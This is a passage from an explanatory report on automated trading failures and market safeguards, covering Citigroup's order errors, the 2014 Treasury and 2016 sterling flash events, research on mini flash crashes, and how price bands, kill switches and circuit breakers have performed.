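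A $4 billion limit would have left plenty of room for ordinary trading, since it was almost 70 times the size of the trade the London trader intended. But a limit that high blocks only enormous errors. If the trader had used the correct box but accidentally added a zero, the resulting $580 million basket would have passed under the limit and triggered only the soft warning for baskets worth more than $100 million. Such warnings can still be useful for errors of this size if they are rare and show the basket's total value.

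Tighter limits stop more mistakes but also interrupt more legitimate trades. Citigroup had an automatic control that suspended orders in a share once its price moved by 5 percent. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, the bank raised this limit to 15 percent. The change may have been sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. At the old limit, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders in May 2022.

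Even when a control correctly blocks an order, staff can make a different mistake in response. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the same price. Both orders exceeded the exchange's size limit, so the exchange rejected them. Citigroup's staff saw that the purchase had been rejected, split it in two and resubmitted the first part. They noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction had ended. By then Citigroup had bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The software listed alerts without ranking them by size or linking related orders.

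Removing a block can also have hidden effects. Nasdaq found that Citigroup decided in January 2021 to turn off a check that duplicated one elsewhere in its systems. Because of a software bug, this also turned off several other controls, including one against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until a client's order went wrong four months later.

### When people limited the damage

In May 2021, a client's order made Citigroup's router send about 600 orders a second to an exchange. Citigroup's monitoring raised no alarm because a bug had disabled the control that would have triggered one. The exchange noticed the abnormal flow at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's technical staff got approval from the trading desk and cancelled the client's original order by 2:45, which stopped the rest. By then the router had sent more than a million orders, about half an hour's worth at that rate, and no automatic control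 had stopped it.

A person also ended the 2022 incident. At 9:07 a.m., the trader checked a separate risk system, expecting the desk to be about $1.1 billion long. It showed the desk $800 million short, and the short position was growing rapidly. The trader returned to the order screen, found the mistake and cancelled the basket at 9:10 after several attempts. Citigroup had been selling about $100 million of shares a minute. At that pace, another hour would have added $6 billion of unwanted sales, unless the automatic controls had suspended more orders first.

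Both rescues began when someone compared results with expectations, using information from outside the system that had gone wrong. The trader had misread the order screen but noticed a short position where there should have been a long one. Cancelling one basket, or one client order, also stopped everything that followed from it. Knight's staff, by contrast, had tried to repair their router while it was still trading.

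People can also respond to problems that no written rule covers. In 1985, officials had several hours to decide whether the Federal Reserve should rescue the Bank of New York, a decision no automatic control could have made.

People are less reliable judges of whether to stop trading when stopping would hurt them. The Citigroup trader had a strong reason to cancel the basket, since the loss grew with each extra minute. Nasdaq's managers would have had to halt the most closely watched share offering in years, soon after convincing themselves that they had fixed the problem. The market maker that asked them for a halt had its own money at risk but could not order one.

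## Do fast trading programs cause sudden crashes or soften them?

Fast trading programs can do either, depending largely on how many prices are moving at once. High-frequency traders often soften a sharp move in a single share by taking the other side, but when many prices move together, they tend to trade in the same direction or offer to trade less. There is little evidence that they start such moves, but investigators often fail to find the cause.

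### Three different claims

People who blame fast trading programs for crashes may mean that the programs start crashes, that they deepen crashes someone else started, or that they supply liquidity on ordinary days but withdraw it when other traders most need it.

To show that a program started a crash, an investigator has to find the first unusual orders and the firm that sent them. Showing that a program deepened a crash requires knowing who kept selling to the remaining bidders as the price fell. Withdrawal from the market produces no trades, so investigators can detect it only from records of the orders that firms cancelled or never replaced. Kirilenko and colleagues lacked these records for the 2010 crash.

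### The US Treasury market on 15 October 2014

At 8:30 that morning, New York time, the US government published retail sales figures slightly weaker than economists expected. Weak economic news usually raises the price of government debt and lowers its yield, the annual return a buyer earns at that price. The yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell by 0.11 percentage points in 25 minutes, whereas a surprise of that size would normally have lowered it by about 0.02 points.

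The strangest move came an hour later, without any further news. The yield fell from 2.02 percent at 9:33 to 1.86 percent at 9:39, then returned to 1.99 percent by 9:45. The note's price therefore rose by about 1.4 percent and fell back, the reverse of a flash crash. Such a move would be unremarkable for a single share, but this is normally one of the steadiest markets in the world. The yield's range over the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. Only three days since 1998 had a wider range, and all of them followed major policy announcements.

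In *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015), staff from five US agencies reconstructed that morning's trading. They could see which firm placed each order, and they compared the day with 16 others, four of which were volatile.

The most active group was principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by computer. The staff avoided the term "high-frequency trader" because they could not define it clearly, and many of the smaller firms in this group did not trade rapidly. Principal trading firms did more than half of the day's trading, about the same share as on the comparison days. In the six minutes when prices rose sharply, their share reached about 74 percent in ten-year notes and 68 percent in ten-year futures. Banks' share fell, but they still traded more than usual because total trading was six to ten times its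 normal level.

Principal trading firms and banks both reduced what they offered. The trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but put much smaller quantities behind them. They normally supplied most of the market's depth, so their cuts accounted for most of the decline. Banks moved their buying and selling prices much further apart, and at times they offered almost no notes for sale. Between 9:30 and 9:45, depth in the ten-year note was about a fifth of its usual level, but while prices were rising, the principal trading firms still supplied about 80 percent of the remaining orders at the best prices.

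They also did much of the buying that used up the remaining offers. The staff examined individual algorithms and found that most of this buying added to positions the firms already held. These programs were therefore not covering earlier sales, as a market maker might harmlessly do after selling more notes than it wants. Other programs in the same group were selling to meet the demand, and the group's overall position hardly changed.

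This is good evidence that some fast programs traded in a way that makes a price move larger, while others softened it. It does not show how much of the price rise the first group caused, because other buyers might have taken the same offers a moment later.

### What the Treasury investigators could not explain

The staff found no single cause. Two large market orders, for 3,000 and 2,100 futures contracts, arrived as the sharp rise began. Neither moved the price much by itself, and traders had sent orders of similar size on the comparison days.

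Some firms were also trading with themselves. This can happen when one of a firm's programs offers notes for sale and another buys them. The firm's holdings don't change, but other traders see a purchase. While prices were rising, such trades made up 14.9 percent of trading in ten-year notes, against 5.6 percent on the comparison days. They also accounted for almost a fifth of the amount by which eager buying exceeded eager selling. Other firms' programs could have treated these trades as real demand, but the staff did not establish that they did.

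A few firms that traded very little that day cancelled a huge number of futures orders far from the current price. The volume of messages briefly slowed the exchange's computers. The staff could not say whether this contributed to the price move.

The reversal at 9:39 is almost as puzzling. Futures traders could see only the ten best prices on each side of the order book. As prices rose, some large sell orders waiting at higher prices came into view, and prices began to fall at about the same time. Most of those orders never traded, so if they stopped the rise, they did it by changing what other traders expected.

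The records also left out trades between banks and their customers, as well as options and interest rate swaps. If a customer's purchase from a bank set off the rise, the staff could have seen only what the bank did next.

### Sterling on 7 October 2016

Two years later, the pound lost almost 9 percent of its value against the dollar in 38 seconds. It was just after midnight in London, when few people trade sterling. The main account is *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The prices in the table come from Thomson Reuters Matching, an electronic platform where dealers trade currencies.

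| London time | Dollars per pound | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | 1.2600 | Heavy selling began |
| 00:07:11 | 1.2494 | £252 million had traded, most of it sales by people accepting waiting bids |
| 00:07:15 | 1.24 | The futures exchange paused trading in sterling for ten seconds |
| 00:07:34 | 1.20 | Several platforms had run out of bids |
| 00:07:41 | 1.1491 | The pound reached its low on this platform |
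| 00:08 to 00:09 | 1.20 to 1.22 | Much of the fall had reversed |
| About 00:20 | About 1.23 | The price settled roughly 2 percent below where it began |

For the first eight seconds, trading stayed orderly and the gap between bids and offers barely changed. Then the price began to jump from one trade to the next. A Financial Times story about the French president's demand for tough Brexit negotiations appeared at 00:07:13, ten seconds after the selling began, so it was not the trigger.

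Much of the selling may have come from banks hedging currency options, which are contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate. A bank that has promised to pay a client if the pound falls owes more the further it falls, and can offset that loss by selling pounds. Those sales push the pound down further, in the same kind of loop that portfolio insurance created in 1987. Some options also start or end when the exchange rate reaches a set level, so a bank may suddenly need to sell a large amount.

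Figures from 12 of the most active banks implied that hedging, together with clients' stop-loss and similar orders, could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales as the pound fell. Only a little over £2 billion of sterling traded on the two main venues in the ten minutes around the crash. The banks probably did not make all of these sales, but the estimate suggests a large source of selling unrelated to high-frequency traders' strategies. Software often carries out such hedging, but a person hedging the same contracts by hand would also have had to sell.

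Nobody knows who began selling, because the trading records were anonymous. The BIS could not rule out a typing error or deliberate manipulation. It found that certain firms' share of trading rose sharply as others left, and suggested that individual firms' actions may have helped push the price well below $1.20.

### Who stopped trading sterling?

Many market makers' programs first quoted worse prices and then shut down when they reached a loss limit or received prices that looked wrong. The shutdowns lasted two to 30 minutes, and many firms needed a manager's approval to restart. Large banks, principal trading firms and firms serving small investors all told investigators they had withdrawn. Many were content to have stayed out, although anyone who bought near the low could have made a quick profit.

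The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) covers about 30,000 trades in sterling derivatives that dealers had arranged directly with clients or with one another. Dealers, including investment banks, normally traded about £32 million a second in these contracts, but only £0.2 million during the crash. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders partly filled the gap, and the non-dealers' share of trading rose from 35 to 98 percent, but this was not enough to stop the fall.

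The drop from £32 million to £0.2 million overstates the dealers' retreat, because the first figure is a whole-day average and trading is always light at midnight. The change in market share is more convincing evidence of the retreat. It is also evidence against the idea that fast firms are always the first to leave, but it does not show how much high-frequency traders contributed, because the FCA grouped them with slower investors.

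Dealers could hedge only 31 percent of their trades with clients during the crash. A dealer that cannot pass on its risk has a good reason to stop trading, whether a person or a program sets its prices. The BIS noted that market makers also sometimes withdrew, and prices jumped, when people traded by telephone.

The BIS also compared the sterling crash with earlier sharp moves in other currencies, four of which appear below.

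| Currency and date | Size and speed | Likely trigger | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese yen, March 2011 | Rose about 4% in 25 minutes | Uncertainty after an earthquake | Automatic stop-loss orders, and market makers withdrew |
| Swiss franc, January 2015 | Rose about 41% in 20 minutes | The central bank stopped holding the franc down against the euro | Automated market makers withdrew |
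| New Zealand dollar, August 2015 | Fell about 10% in two minutes | A sharp fall in US shares | Dealers could not hedge, and withdrew |
| South African rand, January 2016 | Fell about 8% in 10 minutes | Small Asian investors reduced their holdings | Options hedging and stop-loss orders |

The BIS did not name a fast trading program as the trigger in any of the four cases. Market makers withdrew in three, which supports the third claim much better than the first. But some of these explanations rest on what traders told central banks, and a firm whose program was the trigger would have had little reason to volunteer that.

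### Thousands of smaller price jumps

Researchers have also studied much smaller and more frequent events in US shares. Many use a definition from the market data company Nanex, under which a share's price must change at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within 1.5 seconds.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 sudden price jumps that occurred from September to November 2008 and in May 2010. On average, the price moved 2.45 percent in about four-tenths of a second. Slightly more than half were upward jumps.

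Johnson and colleagues had already counted 18,520 jumps between 2006 and 2011. In the final version of their study, published in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, they argued that markets had entered a new phase in which machines interacted too quickly for people to take part. They suggested that the jumps might come from several algorithms reacting to each other. Golub and colleagues said their events made up 27.75 percent of all those in the same six years, which matches the 18,520 total exactly, so the two groups apparently worked from the same list.

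A price jump can be too fast for people to react to while it is happening, but its speed does not show that several programs were involved, because one large order can use up many bids in a few thousandths of a second.

Golub and colleagues traced most of the jumps to a type of order called an intermarket sweep. US rules normally prevent an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but they protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader who sends a sweep order promises to take all of those best prices simultaneously. The rest of the order can then trade at progressively worse prices on a single exchange.

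Suppose somebody wants to sell 400 shares and finds these bids:

| Exchange | Bid price | Shares wanted | Shares a sweep could sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.00 | 100 | 100 |
| A | $9.95 | 100 | 100 |
| A | $9.80 | 100 | 100 |
| B | $10.00 | 100 | 100 |
| B | $9.99 | 1,000 | 0 |

The sweep takes the best bid on both exchanges and sells the remaining 200 shares on exchange A. The price there falls by 2 percent, although buyers on exchange B would have paid $9.99 for all 200.

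Of the 5,140 jumps, 68 percent fitted this pattern. In another 5 percent, an exchange had passed part of an ordinary order to its competitors and filled the rest from its own book. On 7 October 2008, for example, shares in Goldman Sachs fell by 1.6 percent in less than 0.4 seconds and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, all but the first of which carried the sweep label.

This explains how a single order can move a price so far, but not who sent it. Golub and colleagues suspected high-frequency traders because of the speed and because only brokers and traders with special access can send sweeps, but they acknowledged that they were speculating. A broker can also send a sweep for a customer who has no interest in speed.

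They also found some evidence of withdrawal. In 38 percent of the jumps, the best displayed offer or bid never traded, which suggests its owner cancelled it before the public price feed could show the change.

### Do the newer jumps look different?

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied the Nanex definition to 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years and found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. About a third of the 2021 jumps happened on 28 January, when rising prices were forcing traders who had bet against some popular shares to buy them back. Nearly all of that day's jumps were in American Airlines. The higher total in 2021 is therefore weak evidence that markets had become less stable.

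The largest changes in quoted prices tended to follow small amounts of trading, and the gap between the best bid and offer widened before the jumps. Many jumps came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when order books are often thin. The three researchers concluded that cancelled orders probably leave gaps in the book, and that an ordinary market order then moves the price across one of them. This supports Golub and colleagues on one point, since neither explanation requires a chain reaction among algorithms.

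Henrichs and colleagues went further and wrote that interactions involving high-frequency traders did not appear to be responsible for the jumps. Their data cannot support this so firmly, because they could not identify traders and saw only the best bid and offer, so they could not tell who had emptied the order book. If fast firms had withdrawn their orders just before a jump, the data would have looked much the same.

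They also found that most prices stayed near their new level immediately after a jump, and only a few recovered within one trade. Because the Nanex definition does not require a recovery, many of these events are very quick price changes rather than small flash crashes.

### Studies that could identify fast traders

In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) used US data from 2008 and 2009 that let them separate high-frequency traders from everyone else. They counted a move as extreme if it was among the largest 0.1 percent of ten-second price changes.

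One study found that high-frequency traders, on average, softened extreme price moves by buying when others were selling heavily and selling when others were buying. It found little evidence that they had caused the moves. However, they softened them only when one share moved by itself. When several shares made extreme moves at the same time, high-frequency traders used more liquidity than they supplied.

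An earlier draft was more favorable to high-frequency traders, according to *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, a short online summary. In that draft, these traders used more liquidity than they supplied in normal times and supplied more than they used during price jumps, almost the reverse of what their critics claim. The published version is much less reassuring because of its finding about simultaneous moves.

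Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) reached a different result from similar data, covering 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010. They measured extreme moves over 1.5 seconds instead of ten, and found that high-frequency traders made these moves significantly worse while slower traders helped prices recover. For jumps that met the Nanex definition, they called the fast traders' behaviour "ambiguous".

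### Why the results differ

Much of this disagreement could arise because studies measure price moves of different lengths. Suppose a share falls sharply, and high-frequency traders sell 500 shares in the first 1.5 seconds, then buy 800 over the next 8.5. A study of the first 1.5 seconds would correctly find that they deepened the fall, while a study of the full ten seconds would correctly find that they softened it, since they bought 300 more shares than they sold.

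The studies also differ in how rare their events are. A normal US trading day contains 2,340 ten-second periods, so the largest 0.1 percent of ten-second price moves amount to about two per stock per day. The 18,520 jumps in six years average only about 12 a day across the whole US market. A firm may be willing to buy during a dip that happens twice a day but withdraw during a fall it has never seen before.

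| Study | Sample | Extreme move | Could it identify fast traders? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golub and colleagues | US shares, four volatile months in 2008 and 2010 | Over 0.8% within 1.5 seconds | No | Sweep orders produced most jumps |
| Brogaard and colleagues | US shares, 2008–2009 | Largest 0.1% of ten-second changes | Yes | Fast traders softened moves in single shares but not simultaneous ones |
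| Desagre and colleagues | 74 Nasdaq shares, 2008–2010 | Extreme changes over 1.5 seconds | Yes | Fast traders deepened the moves |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 US shares in each of 2014 and 2021 | Over 0.8% within 1.5 seconds | No | Thin order books were the main mechanism |

The two studies that could identify high-frequency traders both used data from 2010 or earlier. Newer data show that the jumps continued, but not whether these traders now behave differently.

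Even when researchers can identify the traders, figures for a whole group can hide opposing behavior within it. On 15 October 2014, some principal trading firms' programs bought as the price rose while others sold to meet the demand, and the group's net position hardly changed. A study of the net position alone would have found almost no effect.

Trading programs respond differently when one share falls than when many do, probably because a firm can afford to hold only a limited amount. Suppose a market maker can risk $10 million and is willing to buy $1 million of any share that falls sharply. If one share falls, the firm can easily buy it. If 50 fall together, it would need $50 million, and all its purchases could lose money at once. It can also no longer hedge one share by selling another that has held its price. A program that softens a fall in one share may therefore stop buying when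 many fall, even though its instructions haven't changed.

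## Which safeguards work?

Automatic limits that block a firm's faulty orders before they reach the market have the best record. They do little to stop a fall that many programs cause together while working as designed, so exchanges also use price bands and trading halts. Price bands prevent trades at prices like a penny a share, but on 24 August 2015 they also paused hundreds of ETFs, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Market-wide halts appear to have done no harm in the United States in March 2020. China suspended its market-wide halts in January 2016 after four trading days.

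### Testing and staged release

Testing can find a fault before it costs anything. A firm runs its program on recorded or simulated market data and checks that the orders match what the designers intended. But people can test only the conditions they think of. Nasdaq's tests before the Facebook offering, for example, used less than a tenth as many orders as arrived on the day. Simulations are also poor at predicting how other firms' programs will respond to a new one.

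In a staged release, a new program trades for real, but only in small amounts at first. If a fault loses $10 on every trade, a program limited to 100 trades on its first day loses $1,000, while one that makes a million trades loses $10 million. Knight installed its new code gradually, but this gave no such protection because customers' orders began using the code on every updated server on the same morning.

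Since 2018, the EU's standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, have required firms to test new algorithms away from the live market. When firms first deploy an algorithm, they must limit how many products it trades, how large its orders and positions can be, and how many venues it uses. Every year they must also test their systems at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. The UK kept these standards when it left the EU.

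An August 2025 FCA review of trading firms' controls found that most firms understood RTS 6 well, but their compliance varied significantly, CMS reported. The review added no new rules, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

The main rule for US exchanges and clearing houses is Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014. It requires them to maintain and test their systems and backups, correct faults, and report significant problems to the SEC. The New York Stock Exchange was subject to it when its opening auctions failed in 2023. That year, the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

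Some faults appear only when several organisations test together. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and industry advisers, describes how exchanges preparing for a joint test in June 2019 discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the day after a full closure. Each plan might have passed its own exchange's tests. The exchanges agreed on a common procedure and tested it successfully in September 2020.

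### Pre-trade controls

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. Their systems must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, appear to have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must keep direct control of these checks and review them regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

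Brokers need to limit a firm's combined orders as well as the size of each order. If a broker blocks any order above $1 million, it will stop a trader who types $5 million instead of $500,000. But a faulty program could still buy $100 million of shares by sending 1,000 orders of $100,000 each. A second limit of $20 million on the firm's combined orders would stop the program after 200 orders.

Knight's router lacked this second kind of limit. RTS 6 also requires an algorithm to stop after repeating a trade a set number of times, and to stay off until an authorised person restarts it.

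The market access rule leaves each broker to set its own limits, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how tight those limits are. Citigroup's mistaken basket trade in London showed the importance of tight limits, though under different rules.

Even a tight limit probably would not have stopped the large sale of 6 May 2010, because the mutual fund company intended to sell 75,000 contracts and its algorithm sent them in small pieces. Pre-trade controls compare a firm's orders with that firm's limits, but they do not check whether enough buyers remain in the market.

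### Kill switches

A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It can't detect problems itself, so its value depends on how soon a person or a monitoring program uses it. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders, and monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds of a problem. The US market access rule does not mention kill switches by name, but US exchanges offer them to their members.

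A kill switch stops a firm's faulty orders but leaves the firm with the shares or contracts it already holds. Suppose a firm has bought $50 million of shares and is halfway through selling futures as a hedge. If it cuts off all its trading, it is left with $25 million of unhedged shares. Staff therefore need to know in advance who can use the switch and how the firm will manage its remaining positions.

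Trading venues in the EU and UK must have kill switches too, under separate standards called RTS 7. The FCA has proposed moving the UK version of RTS 7 into its own rulebook and adding guidance on outages, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. The FCA would also revoke RTS 8, which sets standards for agreements that commit market makers to keep quoting.

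### How price bands work

A price band stops a share from trading too far from its recent price, regardless of who sent the order or why. The US system, limit up-limit down, sets the band around a reference price, which is normally the average trade price over the previous five minutes. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent.

If a share's best offer stays at the lower limit of the band for more than 15 seconds, or its best bid stays at the upper limit for that long, trading in the share pauses everywhere for at least five minutes. The share's main exchange then holds an auction to restart trading (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an SEC staff study).

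The table uses a hypothetical share with a reference price of $50 and a 5 percent band. Five percent of $50 is $2.50, so the share can trade from $47.50 to $52.50.

| Time | What happens | Reference price | Allowed prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The share trades normally | $50.00 | $47.50 to $52.50 |
| 11:00:05 | A large sell order uses up every bid down to $47.50, and the rest of it waits there | $50.00 | $47.50 to $52.50 |
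| 11:00:20 | Nobody has bought the rest, so trading pauses | – | No trading |
| 11:05:20 | An auction restarts trading at $48.80 | $48.80 | $46.36 to $51.24 |

If buyers had taken the waiting shares within 15 seconds, trading would have continued without a pause.

The band is normally 5 percent for the largest companies and 10 percent for most other shares above $3, with wider bands for cheaper shares. In February 2020, exchanges stopped doubling the bands during the first 15 minutes of the day. They still double the bands for the largest companies from 3:35 p.m.

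A 5 percent price band would have prevented the worst trades of 6 May 2010. While Accenture's reference price was $40, for example, its shares could not have traded below $38. But a band does not stop a steady decline, because the reference price follows the market down. A share that lost 2 percent every five minutes would stay inside the band and still fall by more than a fifth in an hour.

### Why ETFs came apart from their holdings in August 2015

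Fears about the Chinese economy sent US share prices sharply lower at the opening on Monday 24 August 2015. According to the SEC staff report *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10 percent below Friday's closing price in the first 15 minutes.

Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reported that more than 1,200 shares and ETFs had halted, but that is probably the number of halts rather than of securities halted. ThinkAdvisor's *How Exchange Rules Can Ease Turbulent Markets* (2017) reported that trading halted in about 100 shares and 300 ETFs, sometimes repeatedly. Together, the two figures suggest an average of about three halts per security.

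The halts made it difficult to value ETFs. Suppose a fund's shares trade at $90 and its holdings were last worth $100. That gap would normally attract arbitrageurs. But if a third of the holdings have stopped trading, an arbitrageur who buys the fund cannot sell those holdings and does not know what they will be worth when they reopen. If they reopen 40 percent lower, the arbitrageur has paid $90 for a fund whose holdings are worth about $87.

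Many arbitrageurs therefore stayed away, and some funds traded at what SEC chair Mary Jo White called "sharp discounts" to the value of their holdings (Markets Media, *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*).

The price bands did not start the fall, because a price must move far before its band can trigger a pause. Gerig and Murphy found that heavy trading and a loss of waiting orders both contributed. ETFs with the largest drops in market depth were five times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. The funds that most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that followed it least. This is consistent with investors using broad funds to sell quickly.

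Many shares had also not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, which still relied partly on people to open trading on volatile days. By 9:35, only 38 percent of the S&P 500 stocks listed there had opened. Arbitrageurs would have lacked reliable prices for the rest even without price bands.

But the pauses probably slowed the recovery. NYSE Arca, the main exchange for many ETFs, limited how far a price could move in each reopening auction. According to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, these limits kept auction prices steadier than on other exchanges but left many orders unfilled. A fund that had fallen far below the value of its holdings could not return to that value in a single auction, and might hit its upper price band as soon as trading resumed.

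Exchanges later introduced auctions that run longer and widen their price limits in steps when buy and sell orders don't balance. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that in March 2020, funds with this kind of auction were less likely to pause again soon after reopening. The group compared funds on different exchanges, so other differences may have contributed.

The late openings also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from working on 24 August. The published S&P 500 index used Friday's prices for shares that had not opened on their main exchange, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 percent. SEC staff calculated from live prices that the shares held by SPY, the largest S&P 500 fund, had fallen by 8 percent, which was past the 7 percent threshold for a halt.

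### The US market-wide halts of March 2020

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the previous year's crash. Under the current rules, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below its previous close, and again at 13 percent. These halts can happen only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

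The fall of about 9 percent on 6 May 2010 did not trigger a halt because the thresholds were higher then. Exchanges lowered them in 2012 and made the new rules permanent in 2022. The EU has no equivalent halt covering all its markets. Each venue sets its own halts, and a 2024 law directs the EU's securities regulator to write common principles for them.

The 7 percent halt was first triggered in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The percentages in the table show how far the index was below the previous day's close.

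| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

A halt is useful if trading becomes more orderly afterwards. On all four days, every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, and quoted prices soon became steadier. Prices fell further after every halt, but investors had good reasons to think companies were worth less, so the falls don't show that the halts failed.

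The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. It consisted of the organisations that run the halts, with advisers from large trading firms and investors, so it was not neutral. Its evidence that the halts calmed the market is also weaker than its evidence that they did no obvious damage. Share prices are usually most volatile just after the opening, and three of the four halts began in the first six minutes, so some of the later calm would probably have come anyway.

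### Separate pauses and common pauses

When a trading firm pauses by itself, it protects its own money but leaves the remaining buyers with more to absorb. Suppose ten firms are each willing to buy 100 contracts, and sell orders arrive for 800. Together the firms can buy them all. If four firms pause, the other six can buy only 600, so the price drops. The drop pushes three more firms past their loss limits, and they pause too. Buyers for only 300 contracts remain, even though each firm followed a sensible rule.

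When everyone pauses together, sellers have to stop too. The 800 contracts stay unsold while all ten firms check their data, and slower investors have time to bid. Trading then resumes with an auction at a single price, so no firm has to return alone to a market full of sellers. This is probably why prices steadied after the five-second pause in E-Mini trading in 2010, while many shares, whose traders were pausing separately, kept falling.

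The official inquiry into the 1987 crash had already made a similar argument, that planned, coordinated halts were far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The Working Group quoted this passage.

Trading halts are harder to coordinate when linked products trade on different exchanges. In March 2020, CME Group staff heard about each halt in share trading on a conference call, then manually stopped trading in share-index futures. This took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts traded. Since October 2020, CME has reopened these futures five minutes before shares resume, so that traders have a current price to guide their orders.

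### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. According to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute, a 5 percent move in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day.

On 4 January 2016, the first day of China's stock market circuit breaker, the index fell 5 percent and trading stopped. After trading resumed, the index reached the 7 percent limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). A sales trader at a large brokerage said investors had rushed to sell because they expected further falls.

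Three days later, the market closed after 14 minutes of trading, as the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016) reported. That evening, China's securities regulator suspended the circuit breaker and said the breaker had amplified volatility.

The distance between the two thresholds probably caused much of the problem. The United States had a similar problem on 27 October 1997, the first time its market-wide circuit breaker was used.

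| Rule | First halt | Next threshold | Effect of the next threshold | What happened after the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | About 4.5% | About 7.2% | Closed the market for the day | The market reached it in 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Closed the market for the day | The market reached it in seven minutes |
| US, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | Another 15-minute halt | The market did not reach it on any of the four days |

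In the first two cases, investors who waited to sell after trading reopened risked being unable to do so until the next day. In March 2020, the next threshold was six percentage points away and would have halted trading for only 15 minutes. Three episodes are too few to prove that the spacing between thresholds explains the different outcomes, especially since the news and the investors also differed.

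### Does an approaching halt draw selling forward?

A rule that closes the market after a large fall may speed up the fall, because investors rush to sell before the closure. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an investor has to sell $1 million of shares soon to repay a loan. The index is down 6.5 percent, and the market will close for the day if the fall reaches 7 percent. The investor thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a closure, and that after one the shares would sell for 4 percent less the next day. On those estimates, waiting has an expected cost of 2 percent, or $20,000, so the investor has a reason to sell now. If many investors do the same, their selling pushes the index down to the 7 percent limit and closes the market.

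*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how markets behave near a circuit breaker's threshold. In the model, volatility and trading rise sharply as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper also reports market data that support the model's predictions. MIT Sloan's summary adds that prices in the model were generally lower with a circuit breaker than without one.

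*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, also found that a halt triggered at a fixed price pulls the market price towards that level. It proposes basing the halt on volatility instead, which weakens the pull.

This effect is hard to find in real markets because a halt happens only after prices have fallen a long way. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they approached the 7 percent threshold. The same pattern would appear if investors were just reacting to bad news, since the fastest falls are the most likely to reach the threshold.

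The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, found in detailed trading data for March 2020 that traders tended to hold back just before the halts rather than trade more aggressively. The group's members have an interest in defending halts, but these data are a more direct test of how traders behave before a halt than the speed of the fall.

The Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. It pointed out that the index kept falling after the halts, so the 7 percent threshold had not determined where prices settled, but traders could still have rushed to sell before the halts. Better evidence comes from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 percent, close to the threshold, and then turned back.

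Even so, March 2020 is a limited test. On 16 March, the index reached the threshold one second after the opening, which left no time for a rush during regular trading. On 9 and 12 March, the index reached it in less than six minutes, after steep overnight falls in futures. Investors had a couple of hours to watch the index approach the threshold only on 18 March.

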